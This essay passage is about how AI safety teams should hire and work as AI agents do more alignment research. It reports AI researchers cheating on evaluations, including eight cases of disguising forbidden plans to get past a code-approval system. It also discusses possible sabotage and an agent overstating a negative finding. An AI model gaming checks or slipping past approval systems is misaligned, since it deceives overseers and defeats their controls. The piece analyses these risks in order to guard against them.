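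The argument is strongest for work that must be repeated for each new model, such as testing for known faults and removing them. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished Opus scored 65 percent on an automated audit for ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished version had already had some safety training, and the audit could not detect any other faults. Even so, a safety team that does this kind of work by hand will probably fall behind.

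Such a team should now hire people who can build trustworthy tests and run many AI researchers at once. It should also budget for computing before it adds another junior to run experiments. A lab can also help its safety staff keep up by delaying a model until they have finished their work.

The main argument against relying on AI is that people may not notice when it is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research or nobody finds a solution. The paper concentrates on another danger, that convincing research will contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't.

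Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, had seen something similar in Barnes's debate experiments at OpenAI. AI-written safety research could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

One of the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues made this kind of error. After a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model, it concluded that no such signal existed. A reviewer who had spent months on the same question saw at once that the failed attempts did not justify this conclusion. A reviewer who knew the subject less well might miss the same error in a finding that a model showed no internal signs of deception, and a lab might then release a dangerous model.

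An organization that takes this argument seriously needs more people who have done the research themselves and can tell when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. It also has a reason to fund theorists who work on how people can check systems more capable than themselves. AI could do some of the checking. In the same test, AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so the test doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

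AI researchers may also be untrustworthy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4 percent). In most of these cases, the AI researcher resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the system that approved its code. None of the cheating produced a method that they reported as the best for its fault. But they point out that these AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that was could be much harder to catch.

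Managing this risk requires security engineers and people who build monitors. Some of them should work outside the team that runs the AI researchers, because a team with a deadline may be too willing to accept a good result. A lab that can't staff this work should give its AI researchers less access and only tasks whose results it can check independently.

### Changing junior jobs

None of these arguments supports a large intake of juniors who only run experiments that others have designed. But employers will need research leads in the 2030s if people are still doing this work, so they shouldn't stop hiring juniors. A small organization that had planned to hire three juniors could hire one or two and spend the rest of the money on computing and AI models. The juniors could then spend less time coding and more time choosing questions and checking the AI's output for mistakes.

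Employers can test for this by giving each candidate a short study written by an AI agent, with its code and data, and asking which conclusions to trust and what to do next. The study might contain one serious flaw, such as a sweeping negative conclusion based on six small tests, along with several harmless ones. A good candidate would find the serious flaw and explain why it matters more than the others. Employers should let candidates use AI tools, as they would in the job, but check beforehand that the tools alone don't produce the answer. They should also use a sound study now and then, to identify candidates who reject everything.

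Fellowships could make a similar change. Instead of one three-month project, a fellow could do three one-month projects with AI doing most of the coding, and write down before each one the result they expect and why it would matter. The mentor would then see the fellow choose three questions instead of one, which might also help employers who find current fellowships too short to judge independence. Some questions need three months, so programmes should try the shorter projects with part of a cohort and compare how the two groups are doing two years later.
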